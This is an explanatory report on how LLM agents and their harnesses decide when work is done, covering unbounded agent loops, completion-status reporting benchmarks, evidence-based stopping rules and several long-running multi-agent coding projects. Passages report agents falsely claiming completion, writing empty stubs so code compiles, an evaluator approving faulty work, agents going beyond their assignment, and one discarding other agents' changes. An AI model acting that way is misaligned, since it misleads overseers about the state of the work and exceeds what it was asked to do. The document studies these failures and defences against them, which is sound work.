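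A bound can also end a run at a bad moment, such as after the accounts have moved to the new database but before the orders have. The harness should therefore record that the bound ended the run, and ideally let the agent describe what remains. LiveKit Agents, a framework for voice assistants, does something similar by switching off the tools when the agent reaches its limit on tool steps, so the model has to reply in words rather than end the run in silence. The usefulness of that reply depends on whether the model can accurately report how much of the task is done.

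### Loops with an exit but no bound

Some agents have no hard bound, and Hou and colleagues built a program called IAL-SCAN to find them. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop". The program examines source code without running it, in four steps:

1. It translates each project into a common form, so that it can compare loops written in plain Python with loops set up through any of eight frameworks.
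2. It maps which operations can lead to which, and picks out cycles that repeatedly call a model or tool or keep adding to the stored history.
3. For each cycle, it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
4. A language model filters out likely false alarms, and the researchers review the rest by hand.

The third step left 340 suspicious cycles in 6,549 repositories. The model cut these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

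Their main example comes from an open-source project called bisheng, in code that connects to Moonshot's models. In outline:

```
finish_reason = none
while finish_reason is none or "tool_calls":
    send the message history to the model
    read finish_reason from the reply
    for each tool call in the reply:
        if it is a web search: add the call to the history
        otherwise: leave the inner loop
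return the reply
```

This loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. `finish_reason` then changes and the program returns the reply. Most requests probably end that way after a search or two. But the exit depends entirely on the model's output, and the code sets no limit on passes, time or tokens. If the model requested another search with probability 0.9 after every reply, independently each time, a run would take ten passes on average, and about one run in 200 would take more than 50. A stuck model may request another search almost every time, which would make the average far higher. Each pass also lengthens the history, so later passes cost more.

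The program can also get stuck after leaving its inner loop. If the model requests a tool other than web search, the program exits that loop with `finish_reason` still set to "tool_calls". It then sends the model the same history again, so the model is likely to repeat the request.

Two other cases involve retries. A planner in a project called LiteRAG requests a plan from the model until it gets one that the program can parse. It discards the parsing errors, so the model never receives the details it needs to correct its format. When the model returns an empty reply, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again, with no limit on attempts. Retries like these were the most common pattern (17 of the 68 cases), followed by tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14).

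A project can also bound the wrong loop. Suppose a main agent hands the migration to a subagent that may take at most 50 turns, and a reviewing agent then accepts the result or sends it back. If the reviewer can send it back any number of times, the total number of turns is unlimited, even though each attempt is limited to 50.

### Why 68 is not a frequency

The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the repositories. The share of all agents that can run forever may differ, because IAL-SCAN covers only Python projects that use the eight frameworks, and Hou and colleagues excluded tutorials and isolated examples.

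IAL-SCAN also misses some loops. The researchers gave the code to Codex and to a plain language model, and found seven loops that IAL-SCAN had not reported. They checked only the 264 projects in which IAL-SCAN had already found a suspicious cycle, not the other 6,285, and Codex hit a time or error limit in 75 of the 264. The results of the filtering step also vary between runs. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the same cycles, they recovered 64 of the confirmed cases on the second run and 60 on the third.

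The 68 cases are places in code, not runs. The researchers didn't observe these agents running out of control, and a loop without a bound may end promptly in nearly every run. IAL-SCAN also deliberately leaves out agents that have a working bound but waste their whole allowance repeating themselves, because source code alone can't show whether an agent is making progress. The 68 cases show that developers ship agents without effective bounds, even though the frameworks offer them.

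### Stopping failures in earlier systems

Records of actual runs are better evidence of how often agents stop badly. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the best-known collection for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using systems in which several agents work together. They read 150 records closely to define 14 kinds of failure, then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks.

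Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, gives each kind's share of the failures. Needlessly repeated steps made up 15.7%. Missed terminations, in which the agents didn't recognise that they had met the conditions for stopping, made up 12.4%. Premature terminations, in which they stopped before finishing, were about half as common, at 6.2%.

These figures are dated, since the models were GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. *Maat* (2026) reports that the percentages have also changed between revisions of the paper. The mix of failures depended heavily on the system. Buteau points out in *multi agent systems fail like organizations* that the system tested on AppWorld often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. Because of such differences, an average over the seven systems doesn't describe any one of them very well.

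Repetition isn't always a fault, either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that investigate technical problems and, with Gemini 3 Flash, found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. An agent may have good reason to rerun a test after changing the code, so a harness that stopped at the first repetition would end many runs that were going well.

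*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer classification that also separates missed terminations, premature terminations and loops. Its data can't be used to update the earlier shares, because the researchers inserted the failures into successful runs and so set how often each kind occurs.

### Whether agents know how far they have got

A model can stop at the right time only if it can detect whether work remains. Wang and colleagues tested this ability on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers. In the telecom tasks, for example, a customer might complain of slow mobile data. They required the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, showing whether it was gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task.

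They worked out the correct tag from the environment, without relying on anything the model had claimed:

1. They replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated phone system.
2. They checked the copy against the benchmark's own conditions for success. If the conditions held, the correct tag was "completed". In 20 tasks, the agent also had to have transferred the customer to a human.
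3. If the conditions didn't hold but something had changed, the task was under way. If nothing had changed, they accepted either of the two earlier tags, because the state of the system can't distinguish them.
4. Only then did they look at the model's tag.

For example, one task required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps. In a run without a simulated customer, the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, but the model still called the tool that ends the run, leaving the task unfinished.

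The table gives the percentage of correct tags at each stage.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, formatting removed | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, formatting removed | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were usually right at the beginning and end of a task and nearly always wrong in the middle. GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task but missed about half of the completions. Claude Opus 5 was similar. It was right 94.7% of the time mid-task and 63.6% of the time after completion. Four other models can't be judged because they left the tag out of at least 90% of their messages.

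The models didn't all run with the same reasoning settings. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning tokens, while Astra and Gemini ran at the lowest effort their providers allow. The differences therefore can't be attributed to newer models alone.

Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already left, and the other 10–18% claimed completion. If a harness stops when it sees "completed", an outdated tag does no harm, but a false claim of completion ends the run. At these shares, very roughly 9–16% of GPT-5.5's mid-task messages would falsely claim completion. That is much better than its 11.5% accuracy suggests, but the harness would still have several chances in each run to stop too early.

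Astra made the opposite error. All its wrong tags after completion named an earlier stage, which would add turns but wouldn't end the work early. Many of these errors may reflect a reasonable policy, since an agent is arguably right to wait for the customer to confirm a repair, even though the simulator already registers success. Outside the transfer tasks, Astra never used the "completed" tag in the 42 messages it sent after the problem was fixed but before the customer had indicated that it was. It also never used the tag in the 18 messages that followed a transfer to a human. In the remaining 75 messages after completion, the customer had apparently confirmed the fix, and Astra tagged 65 of them (87%) correctly. Wang and colleagues don't claim that caution explains the pattern, because they detected confirmations by searching for words such as "fixed" and "thanks".

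### Wrong reports and failed tasks

A reporting failure is a status report that is wrong, missing or unreadable. A task failure is a wrong final state, such as a slow connection or a half-copied database. Either can happen without the other. In one run, GPT-5.5 fixed the customer's problem even though both of its mid-task tags indicated that it hadn't started. In other runs, models reported that they had finished when the problem remained.

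A model can track its progress well and still fail to report it in the required format, as Astra did. It wrapped every reply in JSON, so the tag was not at the end of the message, where the instructions required it. Under strict scoring, Astra scored zero at every stage. The table shows its results with the wrapper removed. A harness that expected the exact format would have received no valid report from Astra.

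To separate these problems, Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks. Every model receives the same history and has to report at the same moments. One script involves moving a meeting and then notifying the participants, with a report due in between. Six of the seven models in the main comparison did significantly worse at reporting before completion than after it, by 29 to 89 points. Most of the errors were missing reports or tool calls made when a report was due.

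The researchers then put the correct stage in the prompt, so that the model only had to copy it. For those six models, this closed at most a sixth of the gap, so failing to track progress can't be the main problem in StageIF. The models often carried on with the task when they were supposed to report on it. The wrong tags on τ²-bench are harder to explain this way, because there the models usually did report but named the wrong stage.

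Another StageIF result is relevant to agents that delegate. In an unfinished task, the researchers removed the tool needed for the next step and stated that another system was responsible for that step. False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although just as much work remained. The researchers made both changes together, so the effect of each is unclear. Still, a main agent that has handed the orders to a subagent is in a similar position and might treat the migration as complete once its own part is done.

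### Requiring evidence before a run can end

If a model's claim of completion is unreliable, the harness can refuse to accept it without proof. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, describes one such method, called evidence-carrying termination:

1. Before the run, somebody writes a contract that lists every item the final answer must contain. For each item, the contract also specifies which calculations are allowed, which people, places or dates the evidence must cover, and how much rounding is acceptable. The agent can't change the contract during the run.
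2. During the run, software records every tool call in a ledger. Each entry, or receipt, includes the source of the data, whether the call succeeded and what it covered.
3. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a certificate. For each required item, this gives a value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that leads from the receipts to the value.
4. An ordinary program checks the certificate. It confirms that the certificate matches this task and this ledger, that no required item is missing, that every receipt exists and records a successful call, and that the receipts cover the right things. It then repeats the calculation and compares the result.
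5. If everything passes, the run ends as complete. If anything fails, the agent receives the reasons and continues.

In the migration, the contract might require the agent to report the difference between the number of orders in the old and new databases, which should be zero. The agent would have to cite a count from each database. If it counted accounts instead of orders, the check on what the receipts cover would fail. If it counted correctly but reported zero when the difference was 4,000, repeating the calculation would expose the error.

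Liu tested the method on synthetic tasks such as looking up values, adding them and comparing periods. Each run started with either all the evidence collected or some still missing. The main comparison covered 22 tasks, with three runs per task from each starting point. It compared the method with an existing model-based critic that judges whether to stop, the same critic inside a controller that makes one attempt to recover when the agent is stuck, and a critic that reads the full record of the run.

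| Stopping rule | Stopped without support, evidence missing (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | Failed to stop, evidence complete (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Critic with controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Critic with full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 97 | 0 |

The zero in the first column is close to what any working checker should score, because the experiment measured stops without evidence and the rule forbids them. Liu also acknowledges that many of the faults in the tests match the checks the method performs. It is more informative that the rule didn't prevent agents from finishing. It led to 97 supported completions, compared with 92 for the controller, and never held up a run that already had its evidence. The full-record critic was more careful than the other critics but didn't stop in about a third of the runs that were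 ready to end.

Compared with the controller, this added only about 0.9 turns and 4,700 tokens per run on these short tasks. A separate test on fixed records gives some idea of which checks matter. Without the repeated calculation, the program accepted all 36 certificates in which Liu had altered a value, and without the check for missing items, it accepted all 36 that left an item out.

Even a perfect certificate guarantees only that the recorded evidence supports the required items, not that the evidence is true. If the old database gives a wrong count, the certificate will repeat it, and faulty recording software could produce a consistent ledger of things that never happened. The method also depends on a complete contract. If the contract's author doesn't know about the nightly report script, the agent can pass every check and still break the reports. This is a serious limit for agents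 that discover tasks as they work, because the contract is written before the work starts. A harness could let the agent add requirements but not remove any, though Liu didn't test this. Many goals, such as readable code, can't be expressed as a value that a program can recalculate.

### Stopping when drafts cease to change

Writing an essay or answering an open question rarely comes with a list of values to prove. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, studied a loop of this kind, in which one agent writes a draft, another criticises it and the writer revises. Such loops usually run for a fixed number of rounds. Semantic early stopping ends them when the meaning of the draft has settled:

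1. After each round, a small model on the user's own computer turns the draft into a vector, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The software compares the new vector $e_t$ with the previous one using the cosine distance,

$$d_t = 1 - \frac{e_t \cdot e_{t-1}}{\lVert e_t \rVert\, \lVert e_{t-1} \rVert},$$

   which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction.

3. If the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, the loop stops. Requiring two rounds prevents a single minor revision from ending it.
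4. If that never happens, the loop stops after six rounds.

The example below uses the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", to which the reference answer is no. A language model assigns the quality score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Draft | Words | Distance from previous draft | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0.54 |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 |
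| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 |

The third and fourth drafts both fell below the threshold, so the loop stopped two rounds early. By then, the answer to a yes-or-no question was ten times its original length.

On 60 questions from HotpotQA, the rule used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, and the average quality score was only 0.004 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A more elaborate version also had a model score every draft and stopped when the score stopped rising. It used 129% more tokens than the full six rounds, because the scoring used more tokens than stopping early saved.

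The best practical rule, however, was to keep the first draft. This used 86% fewer tokens and scored 0.700, compared with 0.670 after six rounds, though that difference could be due to chance. Semantic early stopping can never stop at the first draft, since it needs at least three drafts to measure two small changes. Picking the best draft for each question with hindsight would have scored 0.785, so better drafts often existed, but the distance between drafts didn't indicate which ones. HotpotQA questions have short answers, and an 8-billion-parameter model did both the writing and the scoring, so revision might help more on long documents or with a more reliable judge.

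The method can't guarantee that a settled draft is correct, complete or better than an earlier one, because drafts also barely change when a writer keeps making the same mistake. Only the six-round limit guarantees that the loop will end. Small changes in meaning may also be a poor guide for a coding agent, because correcting one digit in the settings file could decide whether the migrated application connects to its database but hardly move the vector.

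## Reports from long-running projects

Shrivastava tested semantic early stopping on loops of at most six rounds. Other developers have kept agents working on one piece of software for days or weeks, with task lists that had to persist across hundreds or thousands of separate runs.

### Four projects

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes an early design. An initializer agent first turns the user's specification into a list of features, which it saves in `feature_list.json`, according to a talk page from the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026). Coding agents then work in successive sessions, one feature at a time, and leave notes for the next session. Because the sessions don't overlap, two agents can't take the same task.

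In a follow-up post, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tended to end its work early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit, and that the finished applications often looked impressive but still had real bugs. The newer version of the system has three agents: a planner that expands a request of one to four sentences into a list of features, a generator that builds them, and an evaluator that tries out the result.

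The other three projects used many agents at once. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had agents build a web browser. He published a first account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, in January 2026 and explained the harness in more detail in *Towards self-driving codebases*. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust.

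| | Application builder | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | Planner agent's list of features | None; failing tests did the job | Root planner agent's tasks | All 1,448 Zig files |
| Source of new tasks | Evaluator's bug reports | Failing tests and each agent's judgement | Planners, using workers' notes | Compiler errors, then failing tests |
| Claiming a task | One builder, so no need | A lock file for each task | Workers pick up planners' tasks | A script divides the work |
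| Done | Evaluator finds no serious gaps | No end built into the loop | No fixed end | Whole test suite passes |
| Agents at once | Mostly one | 16 | About 2,000 at peak | About 64 |
| Time | About 4 hours | 2 weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Cost | $124 | Just under $20,000 | Not published | About $165,000 |

The application builder's time and cost are for a single run, which produced a music program. The browser's figures are the least certain. Lin puts the peak at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, but he estimates thousands in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). The project had nearly 30,000 commits, so neither rate can have lasted long.

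### How Cursor arrived at a tree of planners

Lin tried five other ways of organising the browser project first:

| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent with a detailed plan | It lost track of the work and often declared success far too early |
| A dependency graph, with agents started by hand | Work went faster, but the results were hardly better, and agents couldn't give feedback on the whole project |
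| Equal agents sharing one file | They spent most of their time waiting for one another and avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, an executor, workers and a judge | Each round waited for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt to new problems |
| One executor that also did the planning | It started too few tasks, did work itself and claimed completion too early |

In the design he kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It creates tasks for workers and can start subplanners for narrower areas. Subplanners can start their own subplanners, which makes the system a recursive agent, but only planners can split work. Each worker has its own copy of the code and no contact with other workers.

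When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a note describing what it did, where it departed from the task and anything it discovered. A planner receives these notes even after it has finished planning, and can respond by creating more tasks. In the database migration, a worker converting the order queries could mention the nightly report script in its note and let the planner decide what to do about it.

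Willison's page includes a screenshot of one such run, on the part of the browser that handles page styling. After what appears to be 46 hours, none of the nine planners had finished. Workers had completed 232 tasks and were working on 111 more, with no tasks waiting. The planners and workers together had apparently sent the model about 12.9 billion tokens, or 38 million per task started.

Dividing the 343 tasks by the 232 finished ones (about 1.5) doesn't give an estimate of the new-task rate *m*, because the screenshot doesn't show how many tasks were in the first list, and with so many workers active, some tasks will always be in progress.

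The rate also depends on the prompt. Lin found that telling the planner to generate many tasks produced only a few, while telling it to generate 20 to 100 led to much more ambitious planning. The developer of a planner like this therefore partly sets *m*, perhaps without realising it.

### Claiming tasks

When equal agents shared one file, each had to take a lock before changing it, so that two agents couldn't write at once. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without taking it. Lin reports that 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. He then removed the locks and had the system reject an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard problems.

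Carlini also used locks, apparently with much less trouble. Before starting a task, an agent claims it by creating a text file in a shared folder, with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents try to claim the same task, git, which tracks and merges code changes, forces the second to pick another. When the agent finishes, it merges its changes with the other agents' and removes the file.

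A likely reason for the difference is that each of Carlini's agents locked a single task, while Lin's agents all had to wait for the same file. Carlini's agents could also choose from failing tests, so they didn't have to work out which tasks would be useful. But the models and the jobs were different too, so this explanation is only a guess.

Sumner used workflows, which are scripts that start agents and pass work between them, to divide up the files instead of letting the agents choose. The agents still interfered with each other's work because they were all editing the same copy of the code. About two minutes into the full run, one agent ran a git command that sets aside uncommitted changes, another restored them, and then an agent ran a command that discards them.

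There wasn't enough disk space to give every agent its own copy of the files, so Sumner banned all git commands except those that commit a specific file. Sumner later divided the agents among four copies, with 16 agents in each. Claiming a task therefore isn't enough to protect an agent's work if agents share files, since another agent's commands can still undo it.

### Tests and errors as tasks

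Much of the new work in these projects came from sources such as failing tests, rather than from a model's ideas about what to do next. Carlini's agents ran the compiler's tests and picked a failing one to fix. A failing test is a convenient task because it already includes a way to check the fix, and it drops off the list of failures when the code works. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

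This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. To split the task, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler:

1. The test harness compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the problem isn't in the files that the new compiler handled.
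3. If it fails, the harness recompiles some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause.

Each agent could then work on different bugs in different files. The developer, not the agents, split the work this way. The method depended on a finished compiler to compare with, which most projects don't have. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini needed another method to find those pairs.

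In the Bun project, new tasks arrived in one batch of about 16,000 compiler errors. Agents had translated all the files before trying to compile any of them. Sumner also wanted to divide the code into about 100 separately compiled parts, and resolving the circular dependencies between those parts revealed the errors. A script saved the errors to a file and divided them among 16 groups of four agents. In each group, one agent fixed errors, two reviewed the fixes and one applied the reviewers' corrections. The groups cleared the errors in 1,610 commits, or about ten errors per commit.

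A branching model with a constant *m* describes this badly, because a single task exposed thousands of others and few of those seem to have led to many more. Anyone who had estimated *m* on the day the errors appeared would have concluded that the project could never end. Failing tests followed a similar course, dropping from 972 test files after the first full run on Bun's test servers to 23 two days later.

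In 2023, AutoGPT repeated tasks it had already finished. Agents are less likely to do this when finished tasks disappear from the list automatically. In the 2026 reports, duplication more often occurs because several agents do the same task at the same time, or because an agent writes code that already exists elsewhere in the project. Duplicated code was common enough that Carlini assigned one agent to find and merge it.

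### Defects found on the way

Some defects don't cause a test to fail, and others belong to a different task from the one the agent is working on. Software teams usually record these in an issue tracker, a database of known bugs and requests. Agents can also file tasks there for a later run to pick up.

Carlini's agents did something similar on a small scale. When one got stuck on a bug, it often kept a document of failed approaches and remaining tasks, which other sessions could read. The Bun team has automated more of the process since the rewrite. A fuzzer, which feeds unusual input to a program to make it fail, runs all day and sends the bugs it finds to Claude. Claude reproduces each bug and proposes a fix for a person to review. According to Sumner, 100 billion test inputs had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

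This queue is unlikely to become unmanageable, because a bug has to be reproducible and people review every fix. A tracker in which agents can file anything they notice has no such limits. An agent can file a task in a few seconds, but a person may need much longer to decide whether it is worth doing.

A defect can also get lost if an agent records it in the wrong place. While translating Bun, an agent set the size of a memory block to 64 instead of the original 2,048 and added a comment calling this a placeholder until the next phase. The comment was in effect a new task, but it was apparently never added to a task list. The change lowered the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit after the merge.

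### Work nobody asked for

Developers call it scope creep when a job grows beyond the original request. In a clear example from Lin, the extra work came as much from a rule he set as from the agents. He required every commit to be free of errors, so a small mistake anywhere blocked everyone. Workers left their own tasks to fix it, often several workers at once, and got in each other's way. He solved this by allowing a small, steady number of errors, on the assumption that another agent would soon fix them.

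It isn't always clear which work counts as extra. The early instructions for the browser were to implement the official web standards, and agents spent time on obscure features that hardly any page uses, though the instructions technically covered them. In Willison's screenshot, one worker's task is labeled "Stretch", which usually means optional, so a planner had knowingly added work the project didn't need.

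Sometimes the developer wants the list to grow. Anthropic requested a program for making retro games, with two editors, character behaviours and a playable test mode. The planner listed 16 features, adding music, an AI level designer and shareable links. Anthropic had instructed the planner to be ambitious and look for places to add AI features. Without the planner, the generator built a less complete program. The same instructions would be a bad idea for the database migration, where the user wants the application to work exactly as before.

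Agents also did less than the developer wanted. The browser was supposed to be written from scratch, but agents brought in an existing page-layout library and JavaScript engine. Lin told Willison that an agent added the engine as a stopgap because other agents were still writing one. Lin hadn't specified which libraries were acceptable. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden ones, which corrected the problem.

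METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that in July 2026 agents being tested at OpenAI took on work outside their assignment (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

These cases show that scope creep happens, but Lin, Carlini and Sumner don't count how often. To measure it, someone would have to sort a sample of finished tasks into those the goal required, those that were optional and those the user would have refused. Lin's records would suit this, since his harness logged every message and action with a timestamp.

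### Deciding that the work is done

Carlini's loop has no completion signal. The harness starts a new session as soon as one ends, and the agent's instructions are to keep going until the result is perfect. One agent ended its loop by accidentally killing the program that ran it. The design keeps agents from stopping early, but someone else has to decide when the money would be better spent elsewhere.

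In Lin's first account, a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. He later removed the judge because agents seemed good enough at finishing what they were told to do. The executor then had to plan, review, merge and decide whether the work was complete, and it sometimes claimed completion too early. Lin blames the number of roles it had. His final design still has no judge. A person can stop a run but can't redirect it.

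Anthropic kept a separate evaluator, which clicks through the application as a user would. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed on what "done" meant before each stage, and one stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator still needed several rounds of adjustment, because at first it would find real faults, dismiss them as unimportant and approve the work. In the music program, it found that a recording button switched on and off without recording anything.

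Bun's agents produced similar stubs, which are functions that exist but don't do their job. Sumner had asked for all the code to compile, and replacing a faulty function with an empty one achieves that. In response, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

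Sumner's final check was much harder to satisfy: every test in Bun's existing suite had to pass on every platform before he merged the rewrite. The suite had more than a million individual checks, and it could test both the old and new versions because it was written in a third language, TypeScript. He also confirmed by hand that the tests were actually running. The rewrite still introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed.

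### Fixed lists and open lists

A developer can see how much work is left when the task list is based on existing files and tests. Sumner could watch the number of compiler errors fall to zero, but Lin had no equivalent count because a browser can always support another feature. A fixed list, however, covers only what somebody anticipated. An open list lets agents respond to what they find, but the developer has to define the goal well enough to keep them from spending a week on obscure features.

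Bun went into real use and the browser didn't, but this doesn't show that fixed lists work better. Lin never intended the browser for real use, and Sumner had a complete working program to copy. Sumner also watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and had Claude change them when something went wrong. Cursor had a translation project of its own, in which agents took more than three weeks to move the company's code from one interface library to another. The result passed the automated tests but still needed careful review when Lin described it.

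None of the projects had a control group, so they can't show how much the lists contributed. The closest to a controlled comparison is Anthropic's test of the game maker, in which a single agent received the same request as the full harness. The harness produced a playable game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to input. But each was run only once, and the harness cost over 20 times as much, so the single agent might have fixed its game with a fraction of the extra money.

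Developers are also more likely to write about projects that succeed. Carlini mentions that earlier Claude models failed at the same compiler, and Lin describes his abandoned designs in detail, but both wrote after getting a result they considered worth publishing. A team that had to throw away a rewrite after its agents spent $165,000 on it would have less reason to publish the details. So the reports show that agents can sometimes keep a large project going for days, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

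All four accounts come from people with a stake in the products. Cursor sells coding agents, and Carlini and Sumner work at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner's estimate that the rewrite would have taken three engineers about a year is his own, although he knows the code better than almost anyone.

The most reliable claims are those that outsiders can check. Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun, which supports Sumner's statement that the Rust version was already in use. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* summarises a review by Chris Lattner, the creator of a widely used C compiler, who compared Carlini's compiler to a competent textbook implementation. When Lin demonstrated the browser to Willison, it displayed Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind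 of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

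## How people plan, and how agents compare

Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to rewrite Bun. People often underestimate how long such work will take, and psychologists have long studied why. Researchers have also studied how people split jobs and when they stop looking for something better, and project managers have developed their own rules for adding work. Much of the psychology research used short laboratory tasks, so it is an imperfect guide to how people run a long software project.

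### Means–ends analysis

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program intended to imitate human reasoning. It used means–ends analysis, which Newell and Simon later described at length in *Human Problem Solving* (1972). The method has three steps:

1. Compare the current situation with the goal and pick an important difference.
2. Find an action that reduces that kind of difference.
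3. If the action isn't possible yet, make it possible. This becomes a subgoal, and the method starts again from step 1.

One of their examples is a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which driving reduces. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes a subgoal. A repair shop has batteries but doesn't know the parent needs one, so the next subgoal is to phone the shop.

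Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud as they solved logic problems, and found stretches where their reasoning closely matched the program's. The method also fits where people tend to get stuck in river-crossing puzzles. They have trouble when they must take passengers back to the starting side, because that move seems to take them further from the goal.

ADaPT, which splits a task after failing at it, works somewhat similarly. But a person using means–ends analysis can notice an obstacle before trying the task. In the database migration, they could see that the new tables don't exist yet and create them before running the copying script.

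### Subgoals that save thought

Means–ends analysis explains where a subgoal can come from, but not why people prefer one way of splitting a task to another. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the result much worse. For example, someone walking from work to the post office might first head for a café they visit every morning, because that route takes less thought, even though it may be slightly longer.

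The model has three levels. At the lowest, a search algorithm finds a route $\pi$ from a place $s$ to a subgoal $z$ and takes time $t$ to do so. The score is

$$R(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\left[-|\pi| - t\right],$$

where $|\pi|$ is the length of the route. If the direct route takes 10 steps to walk and 30 to work out, it scores −40. A route through the café that takes 12 steps to walk and 10 to work out scores −22, so the café is worth the detour.

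The middle level picks the best sequence of subgoals for a trip to the goal $g$, from a set $Z$ of available subgoals:

$$V_Z^g(s) = \max_{z \in Z \cup \{g\}} \left\{R(s,z) + V_Z^g(z)\right\}.$$

The top level picks the set $Z$ with the highest average value over all the trips a person might make.

Subgoals can save a lot of searching. If there are three options at each step and the destination is eight steps away, a blind search may have to consider $3^8$, or 6,561, routes. With a known halfway point, it has to consider only $2 \times 3^4$, or 162 routes. But the saving depends on the search method. Someone wandering at random wouldn't benefit from a halfway point, because they might reach the destination without passing through it.

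To test the model, the researchers had people navigate small maps online. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 navigated well enough to be included. Each person learned one of 30 eight-location maps by making 60 trips. The screen showed the locations arranged in a circle in random order, and only the connections from the current location. Every four trips, participants saw the whole map. The researchers then asked them where they would stop on the way between two places, which place they would set as a subgoal, and which place they would choose for teleportation.

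The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers than random choice did. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better within each column.

| Theory of how people choose subgoals | Stop on the way | Subgoal | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places on many shortest routes | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |
| Lower planning cost, searching to gradually greater depths | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
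| Lower planning cost, searching outwards from the start | 3,403 | 4,413 | 55 |
| Shorter descriptions of the best routes | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
| Clusters of well-connected places | 3,056 | 3,679 | 102 |

One version of the planning-effort model predicted people's subgoals better than the two rival theories of what subgoals are for. A simple rule, choosing places that lie on many shortest routes, did better still. Its predictions are similar to the model's, so Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like it as a shortcut. People probably don't use that exact rule, since it requires working out the shortest route between every pair of places.

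The link between the answers and behaviour was weaker. When there were several equally short routes, participants had taken one through their stated subgoal 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of how often they set them unprompted.

Agents don't automatically weigh the effort of planning in this way. ReCAP, which splits tasks down to single actions, cost about three times as much as ReAct on ALFWorld, and its basic loop doesn't check whether another split is worth the extra model calls.

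### Why people run late

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even after similar tasks have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses:

| | Average days |
|---|---|
| Prediction if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
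| Prediction if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

The average student took a week longer than the average worst-case prediction, and only about 30% finished by the date they had thought realistic. Students also underestimated shorter academic projects, which they expected to finish in 5.8 days on average but which took 10.7.

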